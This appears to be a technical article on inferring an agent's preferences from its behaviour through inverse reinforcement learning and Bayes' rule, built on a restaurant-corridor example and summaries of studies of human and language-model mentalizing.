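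Sometimes an observer can look at how the agent reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The call fits both of these opposite desires, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. The observer would still have to know what each part of her reasoning refers to.

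### When the model is slightly wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct model of the agent doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inference about its reward function. They measure the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5.

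| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Largest possible error for a softmax agent |
|---|---|
| β | 0 |
| The discount factor | At least 0.5 |
| Where actions lead | At least 0.5 |
| The agent's policy | 1, or as close to it as we like |

A wrong β only rescales the inferred values, so their order stays right. The discount factor is different. Suppose a walker with a discount factor of 0.89 goes through the park to the restaurant, and consider two possible sets of rewards:

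- 0 for reaching the park and 10 for the restaurant
- 890 for reaching the park and −990 for the restaurant

With her discount factor, the walk is worth 8.9 under both sets, and they lead to the same behaviour. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 9 under the first set but −1 under the second, so someone with the second set should stay at home. The observer's inference from her behaviour must therefore be seriously wrong for at least one of the two sets.

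The example depends on extreme numbers, which imply a dislike of lunch that few people have. If the park's potential is 10 instead of 1,000, the same error in the discount factor changes the value of the walk by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case and suggest that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is still included.

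An observer's mistakes about where actions lead include mistakes about where the agent believes they lead. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right or on either diagonal. A walker might get a reward of 1 for each outcome, or −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If she thinks the floor is slippery, she behaves the same in both cases. An observer who assumes she thinks it is dry can't tell whether she likes or dislikes stepping to the right.

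Errors about the policy matter because an observer normally has to estimate it from a limited number of paths. If someone eats Japanese on 51% of days and Chinese on 49%, a small error in those shares can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if the observer excludes reward functions that are close to zero everywhere.

### People who abandon their own plans

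The discount factors so far shrink a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

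−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Suppose someone buys a membership intending to use it, but when the time comes she prefers to go home, so she wastes it. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals. An observer who assumes that she discounts exponentially and plans perfectly would have to conclude that she likes buying memberships.

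With any other kind, the observer also has to decide what good planning means. A person who foresaw that she would skip the exercise would save the money and go straight home, but a person who could commit herself to the plan would exercise.

Skalse and Abate's main result is that the behaviour of agents who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. But if a softmax agent discounts exponentially, an observer with the right model can learn how the agent's rewards rank every policy, including which is best. If people discount hyperbolically, more observations and a better model of their discounting won't be enough to work out what would serve them best.

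### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can examine the system that produces a language model's behaviour, which they can't do with Harold. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this access to ask whether poor moves come from wrong beliefs, wrong preferences or a failure to act on them. They recorded 200 paths, containing 3,194 decisions, by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine map drawn in text. It received the whole map at every step.

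To estimate beliefs, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes estimated the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate preferences, the researchers fitted a value to each situation from the model's own moves, assuming a softmax planner with β = 1 that compares the situations one step ahead. They then defined the belief-action gap for a move a as

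gap = max over a′ of E[g(next state after a′)] − E[g(next state after a)]

Here g is the fitted value and E is the average over the states that the estimated belief allows. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move given its estimated beliefs and values. A separate term measures how much the model could gain by knowing its exact state before moving. The researchers measured both quantities twice, once when the model had to move immediately and once after it had reasoned in writing.

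| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Gain from knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact position correct, in states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |

After reasoning, the moves were more consistent with the estimated beliefs and values, although the probes read the model's position less accurately. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from a clearer internal picture of the map. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times, the gap after reasoning was still 0.288, so wrong beliefs are unlikely to explain all of it.

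The estimated preferences are the weak part of this analysis. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four directions would predict 25%. Some of the gap may come from poorly estimated values. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, which makes the fall in the gap harder to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that some of the same moves could be read as expressing preferences instead of failures under a different assumption about the planner. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

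Some of their other evidence doesn't depend on the fitted values. In three cases where the model moved into a wall, it correctly answered a question about whether that direction was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and repeatedly asked it six questions about its current state. The favoured move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Most of these changes therefore didn't come from correcting a belief that the questions covered. However, the model may give correct information when asked but not use it when choosing a move.

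To find out what influences the choice, the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. At 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in only 9.6% of cases. Direct edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing that activity towards a chosen move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Other edits might work better, so the model may still use the information the researchers found there.

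## How the compatible hypotheses are weighted

Bayes' rule gives each ranking a weight, so an observer can say how much more probable one is than another, which a list of the rankings that fit the path would not show. A ranking that fits badly keeps a small weight instead of being excluded.

### The ideal observer in the corridor

The benchmark that Gelpí and colleagues built is an ideal observer. The walker it assumes starts out 95% sure that an unseen restaurant is open, and becomes certain either way once the restaurant comes into view. At each step she takes the shortest route towards her favourite with probability

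P(open) × (1 − ε)

where ε is the 1% chance of a random move. If she can see that her favourite is open, this comes to 0.99. If it is still out of sight, it comes to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The observer multiplies the probabilities of her steps to get the likelihood of the walk under each ranking, then applies Bayes' rule.

The worked figures below come from a simplified version, not from the benchmark itself. In this version a step has probability 0.99 if the ranking predicts it and 0.01 if it doesn't, and the walker takes it for granted that unseen restaurants are open. The move from Room 1 to Room 2 has probability 1, because Room 1 leads nowhere else. (Where two wrong steps are available, the probabilities add up to 1.01, which is slightly wrong but keeps the arithmetic short.)

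In path 2 everything is open and the walker goes all the way to Room 4. If each of the six rankings starts with a weight of 1/6, the results are:

| Favourite | Room 2 to Room 3 | Room 3 to Room 4 | Likelihood | Posterior of each of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.495 |
| Mexican | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| Chinese | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

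The walk raises the probability that Japanese food is her favourite from 33% to 99%. It does nothing to settle her second choice, as we can see by dividing one posterior by the other:

P(JCM | path) / P(JMC | path) = [P(path | JCM) / P(path | JMC)] × [P(JCM) / P(JMC)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that JCM is three times as likely as each of the other rankings. After path 2 the observer gives JCM 74.6% and JMC 24.9%, which is still three to one. A hundred more walks with everything open would not change this ratio, because it comes entirely from the observer's prior.

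The full benchmark may not make the two rankings equally probable. Suppose that 5% of the time the walker acts as if the unseen Japanese restaurant were closed and heads for her second choice. In those cases, a JCM walker in Room 2 would stop for Chinese food, while a JMC walker would still go on to Room 3. Seeing her reach Room 3 would therefore favour JMC by about 51% to 49%. A difference this small depends on how the modeller handles that 5%, so it is poor evidence about her taste.

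### A walk that no ranking fits

Gelpí and colleagues also used a longer version of path 9, in which the walker turns back from Room 3 with everything open and then eats Chinese food. No strict ranking fits, but the posterior weights must still add up to 100%, so most of the weight goes to the rankings that require the fewest mistakes. If Chinese food is her favourite, her only mistake was leaving Room 2. If she has any other favourite, she made two mistakes, turning back and then eating at the wrong restaurant.

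A seventh hypothesis is that she picks at random among the three moves available in Room 2 and the three in Room 3. Its likelihood is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037, while each ranking with Chinese first has a likelihood of about 0.0098. The table shows the weights at each step, with equal priors in both cases.

| After the walker | Chinese first, six hypotheses | Chinese first, seven hypotheses | Random walker, seven hypotheses |
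|---|---|---|---|
| enters Room 2 | 33% | 29% | 14% |
| goes on to Room 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| turns back to Room 2 | 33% | 12% | 65% |
| eats Chinese food | 98% | 34% | 65% |

With six hypotheses, the observer is 98% sure that she likes Chinese food best, but with seven, the same calculation on the same walk leads the observer to think she is probably choosing at random. A posterior of 98% therefore means only that a hypothesis did much better than the others on the list, and all of them, including that one, may be poor explanations.

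The weights also depend on the priors and on how the error is divided. If the observer believes that only one walker in a hundred is random, the random walker ends with a weight of 10% and Chinese first with 88%. If we return to equal priors but split the 1% error between the two wrong steps, the random walker's weight rises to 79%.

Robots that learn from people face the same problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot carrying cups for someone who wants it to keep them close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table, so when she pushes its arm down, an ordinary method treats the push as evidence for something that is on the list. Such methods compare the listed hypotheses with one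 another without checking whether any of them is right.

Their remedy is to infer β together with the objective. If the person seems erratic under every objective on the list, the estimate of β will be low, and the robot will treat her push as weak evidence. In the corridor example, the equivalent is to estimate the walker's error rate e. If Chinese food is her favourite, the longer path 9 has a likelihood proportional to e(1 − e)², which is highest when e is one third. One mistake in three choices is far more than the assumed 1%, so probably either the walker is more erratic than assumed or the list is wrong.

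The observer can't tell which from the estimate. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something that isn't on the list and still act in a way that a listed hypothesis explains fairly well. A longer list makes this more likely. They expect the mismatch to show only after many observations, which an observer of a single path doesn't have.

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, suggest starting with a small set of hypotheses and switching to another set when the first stops predicting well. They tested this on people steering through mazes with varying amounts of information. Switching between simple models predicted the people's moves better than one large model that considered every mental state, and it took less computation. In the corridor, an observer could start with the six rankings and add the random walker once she turns back. But the observer would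 then choose the new hypothesis's prior after seeing the evidence it is meant to explain.

### Where priors come from

Since the prior decides between rankings that fit equally well, we should ask how the observer arrived at it.

The usual choice is to give each ranking equal weight, but what counts as neutral depends on whether the observer lists rankings or orders of criteria. In the earlier example of queues and prices, someone who puts queues first has the ranking JCM and someone who puts prices first has CJM. An observer who gives these two orders of criteria equal weight therefore gives the other four rankings none. After path 2, this observer is almost certain of JCM, while an observer who gave all six rankings equal weight is split evenly between JCM and JMC.

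Giving each statement in a list equal weight causes a different problem, because statements in ordinary language overlap. In their first study, Gelpí and colleagues used 20 hypotheses written by GPT-4o, which they had prompted to make the hypotheses as mutually exclusive as possible. They gave these hypotheses equal priors in their main analysis. Another of their lists is about Alice, whose colleague is booking a restaurant for her birthday. One entry is that she loves comfort food, and another is that she prefers simple home cooking and enjoys comfort food classics. Three other entries would all be true if Alice were a vegetarian on a budget who loves Indian food.

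A short list shows the effect:

- She likes Japanese food best.
- She likes Japanese best, then Chinese, then Mexican.
- She likes Japanese best, then Mexican, then Chinese.
- She likes Chinese food best.
- She likes Mexican food best.

With equal weights, Japanese food has a 60% chance of being her favourite before she takes a step. After path 2, each of the three Japanese statements has about 33%. JCM is more likely than that, because the first statement covers it too. If we divide the first statement's share evenly between the two full rankings it covers, JCM has 50%.

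Similar double counting can occur among the options a person chooses from. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. With two more routes on the right, much like the one already there, 41% went left. A softmax rule that treats every route as a separate option predicts only 23% in the second case. The researchers' model, in which similar routes share their probability, predicted 47.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from the observed 41%. Overlapping hypotheses could share their prior weight in the same way.

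Observers may also favour simple explanations. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), suggest priors that favour rewards close to zero when most situations matter little to the agent. Suppose the prior weight of a meal worth r is proportional to exp(−|r|). Values of 2 for Japanese food and 0 for both Chinese and Mexican food then start with 2.7 times the weight of values of 2, 1 and 0. One Japanese lunch, with β = 1, raises this to about 3.2. The observer now leans towards thinking that the diner is indifferent between Chinese and Mexican food, mainly because the prior gives less weight to each additional taste. Such a prior suits a treasure hunt, where most places are worth nothing, better than a choice of lunch. It also assumes a known planner, because simplicity can't identify the right preferences if the planner is unknown.

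Past behaviour is a more promising source, if the observer has a record of it. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, count how often an agent has pursued each goal G and set

P(G) = (k + count of G) / (k × number of goals + total count)

The constant k is the number of imaginary observations added for each goal. If a diner has eaten Japanese food eight times, Chinese twice and Mexican never, then with k = 1 the priors are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. With k = 0, Mexican food would have a prior of zero, and no later observation could raise it.

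They tested these priors on standard planning problems. In one set-up, the agent had a favourite goal that it pursued half the time. When the observer saw only 10% of the agent's actions in block-stacking problems, the learned prior raised accuracy from 22% to 44%. When the observer saw every action, the prior lowered accuracy from 100% to 66%. Without a prior, an average of 1.5 goals shared the top score in these fully observed problems, and a tie counted as correct if it included the true goal. The prior broke the ties, probably often in favour of the agent's favourite goal when it was pursuing another. In the three other kinds of problem, accuracy with full observation stayed at 100%.

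A record of past lunches helps the observer infer the walker's second choice only if it includes days when her favourite was closed and the observer knows which days those were.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can supply the hypotheses, the priors or both, so researchers don't have to think of every possibility themselves. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a model to generate a small set of hypotheses about each mental state and removes the unlikely ones before the main calculation. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the hypotheses are short programs that might describe how the agent behaves, and Bayes' rule weights them by how well they fit what it has done. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate which goals make sense in a household, so putting food in the dishwasher gets a low prior.

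That kind of common sense is useful, but the model may also supply stereotypes. Gelpí and colleagues warn that it may propose biased hypotheses, which the calculation then passes on. They say particular care is needed where the conclusions could harm disadvantaged groups. For example, a model told the walker's nationality might fill the list with food from that country. Bayes' rule can lower the weight of a bad hypothesis if the walk contradicts it, but it can't add a hypothesis that the model left out.

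Removing unlikely hypotheses early is also risky, especially if the observer cannot restore them, as the longer path 9 shows. When the walker reaches Room 3, the two rankings with Chinese first each have only about 0.25% of the weight, so an observer who drops everything below 1% will delete both. After she has turned back and eaten Chinese food, that observer's four remaining rankings have 25% each, and all of them put Japanese or Mexican food first. An observer who had kept the full list would be 98% sure that she ranks Chinese first.

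### How β changes the weights

The simplified observer used a fixed error rate, so a disastrous mistake was as likely as a trivial one. Under the softmax rule costly mistakes are rarer, and β controls how rare. Suppose a first choice is worth 2, a second 1 and a third 0, and all six rankings start with equal weight. After one Japanese lunch, the probability that Japanese food is the diner's favourite is:

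| β | Japanese first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 95% |

The two rankings with Japanese first share this probability equally, whatever β is. A higher β makes the observer more confident about her first choice but not about her second.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write the posterior of a reward function r after a choice c in a form that shows why:

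P(r | c) ∝ P(r) / (1 + Σ exp(β(r(c′) − r(c))))

The sum runs over the options c′ that the person turned down. If one of them was better than c under r, its term grows with β and the weight of r shrinks towards zero. If they were all worse, their terms shrink towards zero as β grows, and r keeps its prior weight. Apart from ties, a very high β therefore leaves only the compatible set, weighted by the prior.

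They also prove that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones for any β, so an observer who assumes too low a value is only less sure than they could be. But if the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A diner with β = 1 who likes Japanese food best and Chinese second still eats Chinese on 24% of days. An observer who sees one of those lunches will be 95% sure that Chinese is her favourite if they assume β = 3, but only 67% sure if they use the right β.

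In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β for each simulated person from five responses for each of four known goals, then tried to infer an unknown goal from five more responses. When the responses were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true β. They also found that answers to comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low and people are erratic, but that demonstrations become the more informative of the two as β rises and people become more reliable.

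*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that an observer can't identify β unless the goals are known. The diner's choices depend only on the product of β and the value of each meal, so β = 1 with values of 2, 1 and 0 predicts the same choices as β = 2 with values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Most methods fix β in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less.

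Studies disagree somewhat about how well β can account for other kinds of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of error does far more harm than the errors themselves. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further off, and an observer who assumes softmax errors concludes that the two rewards are about equal. Ghosal and colleagues found that the softmax rule gives useful results even for people with systematic biases. The results may differ because they fitted β to each person, while the comparison in *Human irrationality* fixed it at 10. A low fitted β makes the observer draw weaker conclusions from behaviour the model can't explain.

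### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions, because a typical set of observations contains too little information to single one out. For a path with states sᵢ and actions aᵢ, the posterior is

P(R | path) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σₐ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, a; R))

Here Q* is the value of an action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and the product runs over the steps of the path. With six rankings an observer can work this out by hand. With a separate reward for every room and meal there are too many possibilities to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw a sample instead:

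1. Start from a random reward function and work out the best policy for it.
2. Change the reward function slightly and compute its posterior weight relative to the old one.
3. Move to the new function if its weight is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights.
4. Repeat many times.

In the long run, the procedure visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only ratios of weights, so it doesn't have to add up the weights of all possible reward functions.

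The method assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its reward and isn't exploring. A newcomer who tries each restaurant once to learn what it is like would break this assumption, and would appear to the observer to have no strong preferences. In tests on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, the method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. The simulated agents had learned their behaviour imperfectly or looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so the method can work despite some departures from its assumptions.

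### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle the ambiguity differently. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and consider every probability distribution over paths whose average features match the observed ones. Among these they choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is most spread out and adds no further preferences. It has the form

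P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f lists the features of the path, θ gives the weight of each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The maximum-entropy rule compares complete paths, while Ramachandran and Amir's rule compares the actions available at each step. Suppose one road leads straight from A to B, another forks into two roads that both reach B, and all three routes are equally good. The maximum-entropy rule gives each route a probability of one third. Under the action-based rule, the driver first chooses between two roads, so the direct route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. If she uses all three equally often, an observer using the action-based rule will conclude that she slightly dislikes the direct route.

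Ziebart and colleagues compared the rules using over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The routes predicted by the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model. The improvement is statistically significant but small. The experiment with routes around an obstacle suggests a limit, since participants didn't treat three similar routes as three separate options.

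The entropy in this method measures uncertainty about what the agent will do, not the observer's uncertainty about what she wants. The method therefore produces a single set of weights rather than a posterior distribution over possible weights. Suppose the features are the three meals and the observer has seen the agent eat one Japanese lunch. Japanese food gets a high weight, and the other two meals get equal weights because the data don't distinguish between them. Equal weights imply that she is indifferent between those two meals. If she does prefer one, the weights are wrong, and the observer can't tell this from the output.

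### Keeping the whole posterior or reporting its peak

A posterior can be awkward to use, so many methods reduce it to one answer, such as its peak (the most probable hypothesis) or its mean. After path 2 with equal priors, two hypotheses tie for the peak at 49.5% each, so an observer who reports one of them has chosen arbitrarily. The mean is no better here, because averaging values of 2, 1 and 0 with values of 2, 0 and 1 gives 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which again describes the indifferent diner, who is not on the observer's list.

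For reward functions in general, the choice between mean and peak is less clear. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because a posterior often has several peaks and a single one may not be representative. They also prove that the best policy for the mean reward function loses the least on average over the posterior. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), object that the mean includes many reward functions that contradict the observed behaviour. In their example, an agent on a row of five states always chooses the action that tends to take it right, towards a large reward. Under the mean reward function, the best choice in the leftmost state is the other action, which keeps the agent where it is, although the observed agent never chooses it. Under the peak reward function, the best choice in every state is the observed action.

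The two results are compatible because Ramachandran and Amir's proof assumes the posterior is correct, while Choi and Kim's posterior gives too much weight to rewards that don't fit the behaviour. Their agent never makes mistakes, but the softmax likelihood allows for them. In their larger tests with a uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward weights in all four comparisons, but the posterior peak led to better behaviour in three of them. When both methods used the true prior, the peak was better on both measures.

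Neither summary is enough to act on. Suppose an assistant gives JCM 75% and JMC 25%, and has to book lunch when the Japanese restaurant is closed. A wrong Mexican booking costs £1 to cancel and a wrong Chinese booking costs £4. The expected cost is 0.25 × £4 = £1 for booking Chinese and 0.75 × £1 = 75p for booking Mexican, so the assistant should book Mexican even though the more probable ranking puts Chinese higher. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of robustness as one reason to keep a posterior. Another is that a posterior shows which further observations would reduce the uncertainty where it matters.

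Zhang and colleagues train a language model to report several hypotheses with probabilities, for use by a helper that assists people as they work. If the helper waits too long it is of little use, but if it commits early to the wrong goal it has to undo its work. For hypotheses mᵢ with reported probabilities qᵢ, the training reward is

Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | mᵢ) P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The second term is the entropy of the report. Without it, the model would do best by putting all the probability on the most probable hypothesis. Adding it makes the reward highest when the reported probabilities are proportional to likelihood times prior, as Bayes' rule requires. For path 2, with a three-to-one prior and only the two Japanese-first rankings listed, the best report is 75% and 25%.

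Other recent systems keep fewer hypotheses. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) selects the single hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood, and *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* keeps the k most likely programs. In the corridor, k = 2 would be enough for path 2. For path 10, where only the Japanese restaurant is open and all six rankings fit equally well, any k below six would arbitrarily discard at least one of them.

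## What people and language models infer from ambiguous paths

An ideal observer who sees the walker pass two open restaurants to reach the Japanese one divides probability between the two rankings that fit. Real observers may do something simpler, such as settling on one ranking and forgetting the other. Researchers have compared people and language models with ideal observers, often on problems similar to the corridor one. Some comparisons test only whether an observer reaches the expected answer, while others also test whether the observer notices that several answers are possible.

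### A student looking for lunch

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 16 people short animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. After each animation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much he liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

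One animation showed the walk discussed earlier, in which the walker passes the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese one and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. Path 1 in the corridor also reveals a favourite that the walker never reaches.

The ideal observer in this study weighs combinations of desires and beliefs. It assumes that each step slightly reduces the student's utility and that he follows the softmax rule, with the β that best fits the ratings. The researchers also tried three simpler models. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings across 73 scenarios, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

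| Model of the observer | Desire ratings | Belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A student who always knows where the trucks are would never walk towards one that isn't there, so the second model can't explain his detour. The third model assumes a detour takes no effort, so his willingness to make one has little effect on its estimate of his desires. The last model adds up cues such as whether he is moving towards a truck, using ten weights fitted to the ratings, without representing his mind. It matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone would be weak evidence that people reason by inverse planning. The desire ratings are better evidence, because the full model matched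 them much better than all three alternatives did.

However, the 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, according to where the student goes and how many trucks are present, and the desire ratings hardly changed within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07). The figure of 0.91 therefore mainly reflects differences between the seven types. Belief ratings varied more within each type, and the model predicted some of that variation.

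In their 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues reported correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The 2011 and 2017 papers describe the same pool of participants and the same 78 scenarios, so they are probably two analyses of one experiment. The 2017 analysis included the 24 scenarios that stopped halfway, when the student could first see the far spot, but the 2011 analysis left them out. Many participants had found these scenarios confusing, and their ratings varied more. Several rankings still fit the paths in these scenarios, so the 2011 correlations are weaker evidence of how people handle ambiguity.

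### Where people stayed undecided

We can count the rankings that fit each kind of walk, as we did for the corridor. Suppose the student doesn't mind walking and thinks that either truck could be in the far spot. With K, L and M for the three trucks, the counts are:

| What the student does | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|
| Goes straight to the Korean truck | 2: KLM, KML |
| Passes it, finds the far spot empty, comes back | 4: LKM, LMK, MKL, MLK |
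| Passes it, finds the Lebanese truck, comes back | 1: MKL |
| Passes it, finds the Lebanese truck, eats there | 3: LKM, LMK, MLK |

When he went straight to the Korean truck, participants were unsure which of the other two he preferred. When he found the far spot empty, they were equally unsure whether he preferred Lebanese or Mexican food. The ideal observer's judgments followed the same pattern in both cases.

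Participants also made fine distinctions when the walk was unfinished. The animation paused for one frame when the far spot came into view. If the Lebanese truck was there, participants took the pause as slight evidence that the walker had hoped for something else. If the spot was empty, the pause didn't help them tell which truck he had hoped for.

In the last row of the table, the three trucks did get different ratings, although three rankings fit the path. This is possible because participants rated each truck separately. If the three rankings are equally likely, Lebanese food has an average position of 1.3, Mexican 2.0 and Korean 2.7. A participant who thought all three equally likely would therefore rate Lebanese highest and Korean lowest, and so would one who was certain of LMK. We can't tell from the ratings which of these a participant believed.

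Equal ratings are also hard to interpret. A participant who gives Lebanese and Mexican food the same score may think that the student likes them equally, or may not know which he prefers. The average can hide disagreement too. If eight participants are sure he prefers Lebanese and eight are sure he prefers Mexican, the average can be the same as if all sixteen were undecided.

In five of the 78 scenarios, as in path 9, no combination of beliefs and desires explained the student's behaviour. The student took a longer route than necessary to look at the far spot. These scenarios produced most of the largest gaps between the model and the participants in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis excluded them. So the high correlations describe how people interpret sensible behaviour, and we know less about what they infer from a walk that no preference explains.

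The experimenters also designed the student's routes, so no actual preference ranking produced them, and participants had none to recover. The experiment can show that people agree with an ideal observer, but not that they would be right about a real student. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in situations where they don't.

### Rating every possible answer

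A second experiment in the 2017 paper shows more directly how people handle ambiguity. The 176 online participants knew that the walker liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that he kept looking until he found the best cart that was open. They saw only his route and had to work out where the three carts stood. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, but the Colombian one was always open.

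The carts can stand in six arrangements, and participants rated the probability of each from 0 to 10. They were inferring locations instead of preferences, but we would want the same format for the corridor, with a separate rating for each of the six rankings. Someone who thinks two arrangements fit equally well can give both the same high score.

On one route the walker saw the cart to the north, went to look at the one in the west and came back to the north. Participants overwhelmingly chose one arrangement, with the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. In that arrangement, the Afghani cart must have been closed. When the walker went straight to the north, participants could infer that the Afghani cart was there and open, but not where the other two were. When he turned away from two carts without eating, they judged that these were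 probably the Burmese and Colombian carts, in an unknown order.

The longest route left participants less certain than a shorter one. The walker changed direction several times, and different combinations of closed carts could explain the changes. Extra steps may not narrow down the walker's preferences if each one also depends on something the observer can't see.

Across 19 routes, people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the full model. The correlation was 0.63 for the model without false beliefs, 0.46 for the model without travel costs and 0.61 for the movement cues. People's average ratings were therefore close to the ideal observer's even when a route fit several arrangements, although the averages could hide disagreement among people who were each sure of a different arrangement.

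### A language model combined with Bayes' rule

Gelpí and colleagues gave the restaurant problem to language models in several ways. In the simplest, which they use as a baseline, the model reads about the rooms, the hypotheses and the walker's latest move, then gives a probability for each hypothesis. Their own method, LLM-augmented inverse planning (LAIP), divides the work into steps:

1. The language model writes a list of hypotheses about the walker's tastes.
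2. For each hypothesis separately, it estimates how probable each possible next move is.
3. Once the walker has moved, a program uses these estimates as likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule.
4. The posterior becomes the prior for the next move.

Their first study used paths 1 and 9, extended so that both end with a Chinese meal. Only the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican fits when the Japanese restaurant is closed, and no strict ranking fits when every restaurant is open. For the open version, the researchers picked three of the 20 hypotheses as most compatible with the walk: the walker chooses at random, she chooses between Chinese and Japanese food depending on her plans after lunch, or she isn't picky and takes the most convenient option.

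All the methods used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and started with equal weights on the 20 hypotheses. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Japanese closed: weight on the ranking that fits | All open: weight on the three weak-preference hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, before the walk | 5% | 15% |
| Direct prompting | 1.2% | 12.6% |
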